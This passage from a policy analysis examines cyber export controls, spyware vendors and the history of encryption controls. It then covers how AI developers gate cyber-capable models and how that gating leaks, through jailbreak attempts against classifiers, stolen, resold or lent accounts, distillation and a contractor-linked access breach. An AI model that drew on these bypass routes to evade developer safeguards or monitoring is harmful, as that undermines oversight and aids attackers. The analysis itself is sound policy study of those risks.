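None of this requires a licence. A description of a flaw was never a controlled item, and the exploit is intrusion software, which is not itself controlled. The explanation would count as controlled technology, but it is exempt because the researcher is giving it to the company that can fix the flaw, in order to get it fixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) give the same answer, even for a researcher who agrees never to publish. Because nothing in the export is controlled, it does not need the licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

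The researcher might need a licence to send the private tool that generated the exploit as well, because the tool is controlled software and the Wassenaar exemption does not cover it. ACE does cover it here, because the recipient is a private company and the purpose is disclosure. But if the flaw were in equipment run by a Chinese telecoms operator in which the state owned a quarter of the voting shares, the operator would count as a government end user. The researcher could still explain the exploit to the operator's engineers but would need a licence to send them the tool.

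Suppose an American firm wants to sell China's national police a tool that breaks into phones and controls the software it leaves there. The sale passes the first two questions because the tool is a cybersecurity item and China is not on the embargo list. It fails the third because police are government end users and China has neither of the exceptions given to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, so the firm has to apply for a licence.

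The fifth question matters more if the buyer is a police force in an allied country outside Group D. ACE would allow the sale if the police wanted the tool to test their own network. But if they wanted to break into suspects' phones, the owners would not have agreed. The condition has no exception for a court order, so on a literal reading the firm would need a licence for this sale as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart* shortens the condition to "unauthorized surveillance", which an exporter could easily take to mean surveillance without a warrant.

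### What remained uncertain or burdensome

The exemptions work best when somebody is responsible for fixing a particular flaw. Researchers also exchange exploit techniques to understand them, without planning a patch. Commenters asked BIS to exempt both this routine sharing and work to prevent future incidents. BIS refused, saying in the Federal Register (2022) that much of what they described, such as information about attackers' tactics or about which products have flaws, had never required a licence.

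The Wassenaar exemption would probably not have covered the detailed know-how for building exploits that the British student Grant Willcox wanted to discuss with foreign experts, because those experts were not responsible for repairing the tool he had defeated. Under the US exemption, ACE, an American student in his position could send the same explanations to private experts in most countries, though not to an independent researcher in China.

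The term "government end user" also creates difficulty because it includes anyone acting on a government's behalf. One company told BIS that it would have to check the affiliations of researchers and bug-bounty hunters (people who report flaws for a reward) before communicating with them, and that this would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check affiliations but kept the requirement because Group D governments could otherwise get the tools through intermediaries.

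In one example from the FAQs, an American incident responder plans to train the defenders of a partner company in a restricted country. ACE covers sharing controlled tools and know-how with the company's own staff, but the trainer needs a licence because the company has also invited a few local officials.

Several commenters found the rule hard to follow, and BIS itself made mistakes in drafting it. The October 2021 version accidentally let police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan receive any cybersecurity item for investigations, when BIS had meant to allow only digital evidence. The larger gap involved encryption. Many commercial penetration-testing products contain encryption, which puts them under older controls with their own licence exception, so a seller could have escaped ACE's condition about unauthorised use by adding encryption to a hacking tool. BIS closed both gaps in May 2022, but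 the opening paragraph of section 740.22 still cites the wrong paragraph for the condition about unauthorised use.

BIS estimated that paperwork for the whole rule would cost $2,520 a year. It expected 170 extra licence applications, only 50 of them under the new entries for intrusion tools and know-how, and allowed 29.6 minutes for each at $30 an hour. The estimate excludes the time lawyers spend working out whether an application is necessary, which is probably most of the expense. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, though BIS noted that nobody had supplied a better one. The expected number of applications is more informative than the cost estimate. Symantec alone had predicted at least 1,000 under the 2015 draft. Both numbers are forecasts, but a difference in method alone can't explain so wide a gap.

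### From what a tool does to who receives it

The revised controls still start from a technical description that covers tools used by both attackers and defenders. The exemptions distinguish the two groups by who will receive the item, what they will do with it, and whether the target's owner has agreed. AI developers ask customers similar questions in their verified-access programmes.

A control based on end use is only as reliable as the exporter's knowledge of the customer. A buyer can lie about the purpose, and an honest recipient can pass the item on. Arms-control specialists raised this objection to end-use decontrol, and the negotiators did not refute it. They accepted the risk because a control based on function alone was obstructing the people who repair software.

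Agreeing these exemptions and putting them into US law took a little over eight years, from December 2013 to March 2022. International negotiation took about half of that time. The United States spent the other half turning the agreed text into a domestic rule, which a more determined government could have done faster. Countries that adopted the 2013 text promptly exposed their defenders to its faults, but Korzak argues that America's late adoption limited or postponed any effect the controls might have had on spyware. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, a restriction on an AI model could not wait eight years for corrections, so its exemptions for defenders would have to work more or less from the first day.

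## Whether export controls contained spyware and encryption

The 2013 controls hindered defenders, but they might still have been worthwhile if they had also kept spyware from governments that use it against journalists and dissidents. Twelve years later the trade was still large. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) counted 43 companies making spyware in 18 countries in August 2025. The count is weak evidence of whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how many companies there would have been without them. The histories of individual companies are more informative because they show what stopped a sale or closed a business.

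### Four companies

Hacking Team, the Milan company whose emails leaked in 2015, faced its first serious restriction before the Wassenaar list applied to it. In 2014 a campaign group told the Italian economy ministry that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt seemed to be using the company's spyware. The ministry responded by using a catch-all power to require licences for items on no control list, and Hacking Team had to seek approval for every export. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the company fought the measure through its government contacts, warning that it could destroy the business.

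The EU's version of the Wassenaar list took effect around the start of 2015. That April, the ministry replaced the individual approvals with a global licence covering 46 countries, including Egypt, Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Ethiopia (Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* names them all). Supervision thus became looser at about the same time as the list-based control took effect.

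The leak that July exposed the company's customers, but the ministry left the licence in place for another nine months. It revoked the licence in spring 2016, shortly after the murder of the Italian researcher Giulio Regeni in Cairo had soured relations with Egypt. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Hacking Team could still sell freely inside the EU and apply for licences elsewhere, which its spokesman expected it to get (*Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed*, 2016). Export law allowed the ministry to revoke the licence, but it probably did so because of the leak and the diplomatic crisis. The company now operates as Memento Labs (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, *Mythical Beasts*, 2025).

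FinFisher, a Munich spyware company, offers the strongest case for the export control list. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts that researchers found evidence of its spyware in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar in 2013, though its maker at the time denied that the products were FinFisher's. In 2019 four organisations filed a criminal complaint in Germany over spyware aimed at the Turkish opposition. Prosecutors searched the company's premises in 2020 and later moved to seize money from its accounts. FinFisher filed for insolvency and closed in early 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. The criminal case rested on the licensing requirement and closed the business, but it came several years after the sale.

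Intellexa, which sells the phone spyware Predator, has been harder to control. *Markets matter* (Messieh 2024) describes it as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Its founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, worked from Cyprus until police there began investigating a surveillance van he had shown to a journalist in 2019. He then moved the business to Greece. The move gave him a different licensing authority, but he was still subject to the EU's export rules, which both countries apply.

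Bromley and Maletta cite a press report that the Greek government admitted licensing an export of Predator to Madagascar. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* reports that a European Parliament inquiry concluded Greece had also facilitated an export that ended up with Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of war crimes.

The United States put more pressure on Intellexa than Europe did. In July 2023 the Commerce Department added four of the group's companies, in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary, to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list with American goods or technology. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions in March 2024. Sanctions disrupted the business but did not close it. Researchers at the security firm Recorded Future saw Predator's activity drop and then pick up again by September,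 and Amnesty International was still documenting its use in December 2025.

The United States added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, to its Entity List in November 2021, along with its competitor Candiru. Israel's defence ministry already required licences for NSO's exports and had granted them. The American listing hurt NSO more than the licence requirement did. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned within weeks that NSO might default on its debts, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37. Journalists had exposed dozens of Pegasus targets that summer, and the publicity probably contributed to both the American listing and Israel's cut.

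In 2025 an American jury also ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million over attacks on its users. A judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, not who can invest in it. Graham and colleagues found that an American firm, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after Candiru's listing. NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had acquired control of the company.

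### Where spyware still comes from

Bromley and Maletta found 43 spyware makers, including 11 in Israel, 9 in Italy and 5 in India. Eighteen of the 43 are in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, but all except two Chinese companies are in Israel, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which have written the Wassenaar list into their own law. The true number is probably higher, since Bromley and Maletta had fewer sources on China and Russia.

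Israel has the Wassenaar list in its national law, but Korzak notes that its controls on intrusion software are less stringent than what Wassenaar members agreed in 2013. Members also tell one another when they refuse a licence to a customer outside the group, and Israel has no formal part in that exchange.

I think national discretion over licences is the larger gap, because it affects members too. Wassenaar's guidance on human rights covers exports of conventional weapons but not of dual-use items. Since 2021 the EU has told its members to consider human rights before licensing surveillance tools, but a government can consider them and still approve the sale. Human Rights Watch sent freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states and found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, among others.

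Many of these governments also buy spyware. According to the Atlantic Council's survey, fourteen EU countries have bought it from NSO alone. This also limits what exposure can achieve. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that European victims face years of litigation and get few answers because governments invoke national security.

Still, licensing stopped some sales. EU governments reported 16 licences and 13 refusals for tools in the intrusion-software category for 2017, the only year for which Bromley and Maletta can break refusals down by type. Some of these tools may have been advanced penetration-testing products. Nobody has published whether the refused customers bought elsewhere.

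Some customers certainly had other ways to buy spyware. After export controls restricted the Israeli vendor QuaDream, it set up a subsidiary abroad to reach the European market. Ten brokers and resellers in Mexico handled Pegasus sales, apparently using contracts that hid both the product and its maker. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), in *Mythical Beasts*, describe "stepping stone" countries, whose permissive rules make it easier to move spyware onward. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, writes that intermediaries have arranged deals that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. If so, the controls at least made those deals more expensive, because someone had to pay the intermediary.

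The Atlantic Council's database of spyware companies, investors and individuals grew from 435 entries to 561 between its first two editions, but only 43 of the 130 additions were new in 2024. Many of the others were older entries missing from the first edition, so part of the increase reflects better coverage rather than market growth. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number of countries that have bought commercial intrusion software at about 100 in April 2026, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns Cybersecurity Naivety Must End* (2026). Because this count includes every country that has ever bought the software, it cannot fall and so can't show whether controls reduced sales. It does show that controls did not confine spyware to a small group of states.

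### Encryption

The United States began controlling software earlier and did so for longer. Until the 1970s, the market for commercial encryption was small and the most advanced techniques were classified, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). So few people knew how to make encryption that a government could limit its spread. The State Department put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and submarines, as the podcast Darknet Diaries recounts.

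In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules covered the program on a disk but not on paper, so a reader abroad could legally scan the pages and rebuild the software. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997.

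The government relaxed its controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. By January 2000 companies could export retail products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

Before the rules changed, companies that wanted to sell abroad had to weaken their products. Netscape made one browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and another with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys. But as a Packt book points out, Netscape could not really keep a freely downloadable program inside the country.

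American websites had to support the weak ciphers too, so that foreign browsers could connect, and many servers still accepted them in 2015, fifteen years after the government had given up on export-grade encryption. This put Americans' own connections at risk. In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone able to alter traffic between a browser and a website could request a 512-bit "export-grade" RSA key from the site. A bug in many browsers made them accept the key even though they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could then break it with about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. Logjam, disclosed that May, forced a similar downgrade in Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a correctly written browser could be vulnerable.

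### The argument that cyber export controls do not work

When the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, critics inferred from this history that such controls do not work on cyber capability. Spyware spread despite the 2013 list, and strong encryption despite the Munitions List. Both are software, which crosses borders easily. The critics argued that a model is software too, so controlling it will burden honest users and barely hinder anyone else.

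Encryption did spread despite export controls, as the critics say. But the government also gave up the controls because online commerce needed strong encryption and foreign companies were ready to sell it. It had also changed its mind, at least in part, about whether the technology ought to spread. Wide use of encryption made most people safer, which is much harder to say of tools for breaking into phones.

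The spyware record supports them less than they suggest. The 2013 list only required licences, and governments often granted them. Italy willingly let Hacking Team sell to Egypt under a global licence, so the sale is not evidence that a licensing authority could not have stopped it. When authorities did act, they closed FinFisher and damaged NSO, but they did not contain spyware, because a government that one vendor turned away could try dozens of others. Separate national licensing systems will therefore not reliably keep a tool from a determined state while many suppliers are willing to sell it.

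The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) draws a similarly limited lesson. It argues that rules built around named companies and countries lag behind a market where vendors can open a subsidiary elsewhere, but it explicitly says this is no reason to abandon export controls on frontier AI.

### Copied programs and hosted models

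The critics' argument also depends on a model being as easy to copy as PGP. That is roughly true of an open-weight model, but not of a closed-weight model that runs on its developer's servers.

| | Copied program, such as PGP | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a working copy? | Every user | The developer and its hosting partners | Anyone who downloads it |
| Can the supplier stop someone using it? | No | Yes, by closing the account | No |
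| Who can build an equivalent? | A small team of programmers | A few companies with very large computing budgets | Few can train one from scratch, but many can modify it |
| What does a user need to run it? | An ordinary computer | An account | Possibly a hundred high-end chips for the largest models |

Commercial spyware falls between a copied program and a hosted service. Customers may install it on their own equipment, but the spyware depends on exploits that stop working when phone makers patch the flaws, so customers keep needing new ones from the vendor. This helps explain why closing a vendor or cutting off its finances can matter even after it has delivered the product.

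The lesson of the PGP book mostly does not apply to a hosted model, because customers receive answers and not code they can print and rebuild, although distillation and theft of the weights remain possible. The developer can also act much faster than a licensing office, though legitimate users can lose access just as quickly. Anthropic suspended access to its two models in June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. By contrast, revoking Hacking Team's licence restricted its future exports but did not remove the spyware its customers already had.

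The lesson about middlemen does apply to AI. A restricted Chinese company can buy AI services through a subsidiary in Singapore, much as QuaDream used a subsidiary to reach Europe, and the seller has to work out who is behind the account. A legal question also applies to both. Some spyware vendors seem to offer their tools as an online service, and Bromley and Maletta report that governments still have to decide how export controls apply when a foreign customer uses software without downloading it. A government that wants to require licences for access to a hosted model faces the same question.

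Export-grade encryption shows the risk of giving outsiders a weaker version of a technology. A developer can replace a weakened hosted model centrally, so it would not stay in other people's software for fifteen years, as export-grade encryption did. But Americans run software that foreigners maintain. If those maintainers get only a weaker model, the flaws they miss remain in American systems too.

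Almost all of the PGP experience applies to open-weight models. Controls can work only before publication, and one country's law does not stop a developer in another from publishing. Releasing weights is in one respect worse than carelessly licensing spyware, because it makes the model available to everyone, while the licensing decision in Athens gave Predator to only one more customer. Hardware is the main remaining obstacle, because governments can count and control chips more easily than files. The need for hardware may keep out an amateur, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can rent or buy the machines.

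## How access to frontier models is restricted, and how it leaks

The developer of a hosted model can decide who gets an account, what each kind of user may ask for, and when to close it. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried several combinations of these controls on their best cyber models. Premise 2 of the case for restriction is that the controls keep out the people they target, and there is now some evidence on how well they do this.

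### Release to selected organisations

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic picked the users itself. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About forty other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

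This is the strictest kind of restriction, because a stranger without an account cannot even try to jailbreak the model. But it depends on every partner guarding its accounts, staff and contractors. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. Anthropic requires new members to meet security standards, which should lower the risk per member, but nobody has published a figure for that risk.

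People have also disputed the choice of partners. The Trump administration reportedly fought a plan to add 70 organisations, according to Just Security, while European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. OpenAI objected to the whole approach, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Even so, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that both companies were working with government agencies that April to decide who would get their models.

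### Identity checks and tiers

OpenAI's alternative, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026. Users send a photo of a government-issued ID, which the verification company Persona processes, and OpenAI's ordinary models then block less of their security work. In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added a higher tier with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Willison (2026) pointed out that users still had to apply separately for this model. OpenAI was therefore also selecting who could use its highest tier, though it planned to admit many more users.

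By August OpenAI was offering two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen requests to the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the models respond to requests for advanced attack work, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on this test because Sol itself refused nearly everything. The barrier that matters for exploit work is therefore the one between Blue and Red. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the test measures whether a model responds, not whether the response would work.

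An identity check deters people who cannot risk giving their name, and it lets a developer ban a person as well as an account. It does not reveal what a verified person intends to do. An employee of a legitimate security firm who sells exploits on the side will pass the check, as will a front company with convincing documents. Export officials accepted the same weakness when they exempted exports based on their end use.

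Accounts can also change hands after the check. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys. These make an account much harder to steal but do not stop its owner from lending it.

### General release behind classifiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers check each request for signs of risky work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers any request they flag, and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. Both models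 went offline on 12 June because of a US government order, and returned on 1 July.

The main threat to this arrangement is a universal jailbreak, a prompt or program that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and found none. An outside partner tried single requests for help with attacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

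According to Anthropic, the British institute AISI did better, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That falls short of a working bypass, but a well-funded attacker would have much more time. Anthropic concedes that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible. It wants to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the people using them.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model with this rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model to the public in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's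 cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That leaves 8.5% that got past the model's own refusals, though separate classifiers may catch some of these. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one trick will probably refuse similar ones. But repeated attempts still improve an attacker's odds, so a developer needs to notice them. OpenAI says it now looks for abuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

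Classifiers therefore stop people who ask openly or copy a published trick, and they slow down more skilled attackers. They are a weaker barrier than Glasswing in one respect, because anybody with an ordinary account can send requests to a system that contains the full capability and keep trying to get past the classifiers.

Developers also have to decide which cyber tasks a model may perform. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic allows its later model Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities but uses classifiers to block exploit generation, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs. The company is in effect assuming that a model helps attackers most by writing exploits.

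In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through products that return only a particular result, such as a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That seems right for exploits but less clearly right for flaws, because a suggested patch shows its reader where the flaw is, just as a published patch does. A dishonest customer who scanned somebody else's software would learn its flaws but would still have to write the exploit.

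### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring catches some of what the classifiers miss, usually after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly because an attacker can split an operation into many requests that each look harmless. Banning an account hinders an attacker who can't easily get another. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them before Anthropic banned their accounts.

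Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see all use of its models. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores none of their data, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lets eligible members of its verification programme keep such an arrangement. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models for customers with these contracts and for those who use the models through another company's platform, because it may not know who the user is.

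### Who can use the strongest cyber models in December 2026

The two strongest models are Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, both from November. Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on a test of cyber scenarios and GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, but each company ran the test on its own set of tasks, so the scores don't show which model is better.

GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI says the rest will get access later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

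Mythos 5.2 is available more widely than people would expect from its name. Since October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
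| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a paid plan, a passport and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Researchers in this tier still do not get help developing exploits. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had limited its best cyber model to about fifty organisations.

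The upper tiers have stricter requirements. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one recognised proof of its work, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show that it has at least two testers with recognised certificates, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work for a client. Both kinds of firm must also declare that they run background checks and that staff work on company devices. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government, and the Glasswing members are moving into that tier.

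Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards left on.

### Leaks of access

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it two weeks later. They belonged to a private online group that collects information about unreleased AI models, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by The Next Web. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used leaked information about the company's practices, according to Fortune (2026).

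The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which leave little doubt that it had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but it is unknown whether anyone more dangerous gained access the same way.

This is the most damaging evidence against premise 2, because hobbyists got past the strictest restriction immediately. It would have been worse if they had copied the weights, because as long as the model stays on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, Anthropic can close a route like this once it finds it.

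One company's restrictions also limit attackers only as much as its competitors' restrictions do. On 7 May, a month after Glasswing began, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos Preview, though Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test (Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)). From then on, an attacker who could not get past Anthropic's checks could try OpenAI's. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

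Resale is a much bigger leak, but it gives buyers less. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, where intermediaries known as "transfer stations" buy access abroad and resell it. Some charge as little as a tenth of the official price. They do this partly by using stolen credentials, partly by secretly substituting other models, and partly by selling their customers' prompts and answers as training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. The trade clearly exists, since sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that the customers extend well beyond AI laboratories and have a wide range of motives.

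Buyers mostly get ordinary access, with the classifiers still in place. Resale gets around bans and geographical limits but doesn't unlock the cyber capability of Mythos. A stolen account would unlock it only if the account's owner had passed verification. This is presumably why Anthropic makes verified organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys in the lowest tier from 15 December.

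The trade also weakens monitoring. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* points out that activity is much harder to trace to its source when an attacker works through a stolen account.

### Distillation

Distillation can transfer abilities from a strong model without a break-in. A developer sends the model many requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Each request can be for acceptable work, such as fixing a bug or planning a piece of software, so it need not trigger safeguards against cyber misuse. The new model gains the kinds of ability shown in the answers, but it does not get the original's weights and learns little about tasks missing from the answers.

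In February 2026 Anthropic reported that a single network of intermediaries had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts as part of coordinated distillation by Chinese laboratories. A White House memorandum in late April accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American models. ChinaTalk argues that both documents are mistaken about the intermediaries, which it says exist mostly to serve ordinary customers rather than to help a few laboratories extract American models. If so, the number of fraudulent accounts is weak evidence of how much distillation takes place. But resellers also sell their customers' conversations, so a laboratory could obtain training data without sending any requests itself.

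It is reasonably well established that Chinese organisations collect the outputs of American models on a large scale, although the most detailed evidence comes from company records that outsiders cannot check. It has not been established how much these outputs contributed to any particular Chinese model.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* treats this as unproven, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' questions.

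Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot would have had to do this quickly, because Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then again from July, and British and American government testers had published their evaluation of Kimi K3 by early August. The timing does not rule out the accusation, since a developer can add distilled data late in training, but Kratsios's statement alone does not prove it.

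The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a model trained on Claude's answers might match Claude at programming but still lack the skill of writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those answers would contain few good examples of exploit writing. This hypothesis would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. In the government evaluation, it did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the leading American models did so in 20.

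If this is correct, safeguards keep the most dangerous skill out of copied models as well as stopping individual misuse. A simpler explanation is that exploit writing is hard, and a somewhat weaker model may fall far behind on it even without filtering, as Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 did in the Firefox test. The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results show that these models have skills the public cannot easily reach, but not what Moonshot trained on. A proper test would train the same model twice, once on filtered answers and once on unfiltered answers, and compare the exploits each version writes.

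Filtering may also protect less than the hypothesis implies. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and harmless-looking requests can transfer those abilities. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, so it has some ability to carry an attack through a network, regardless of what Moonshot left out of its training.

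Capability could also leak through the verified tiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber answers nearly all the requests that the ordinary model refuses, so a dishonest customer with Red access could collect the examples that filtering removes from public outputs. Stored records and caps on users make this harder to do unnoticed.

### Which attackers the restrictions bind

Nearly all of these measures are a real obstacle to opportunists, meaning people with little skill or money. They are unlikely to pass as a penetration-testing firm, and a published jailbreak will probably fail. If they buy a resold account, they get the filtered model. Premise 2 holds fairly well for them as long as they need a closed-weight model, but many may use something else. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals.

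Organised criminals can buy stolen accounts in bulk and replace the ones they lose, so bans alone will not stop them. They can also pay someone to spend months looking for a jailbreak. Classifiers combined with monitoring are the main obstacle, since a jailbreak that took months to find loses its value once the developer notices it. Verification may also slow them down. A new testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team tier has to wait until its registration is a year old, unless it has other proof of its work. A gang with skilled hackers could perhaps avoid the wait by having its front company report a flaw and receive public credit. A gang that already controls a suitable company, or breaks into a genuine testing firm, would not need to do this.

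Intelligence services are the hardest to keep out. They can maintain front companies for years and recruit people inside a developer or one of its partners. They can also seek similar models from laboratories in their own countries. The Chinese company 360 Technology said in June that it had built its own version of Mythos, though its announcement does not show that the two are equal. Some governments are approved users, because Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, which test defences by attacking them.

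For a hostile intelligence service, customer checks mostly make access harder and exposure more likely. If the service stole the model's weights, none of the account controls would matter, so the important restriction would be the developer's own security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company protected Astra with stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of the model. Outsiders cannot check whether those measures would stop a determined intelligence service.

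## The US export order on two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government added its own restriction to Anthropic's. For eighteen days, Anthropic needed an export licence to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. It could not tell which users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

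### From launch to withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. According to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch, and a person close to the company said officials had approved its release.

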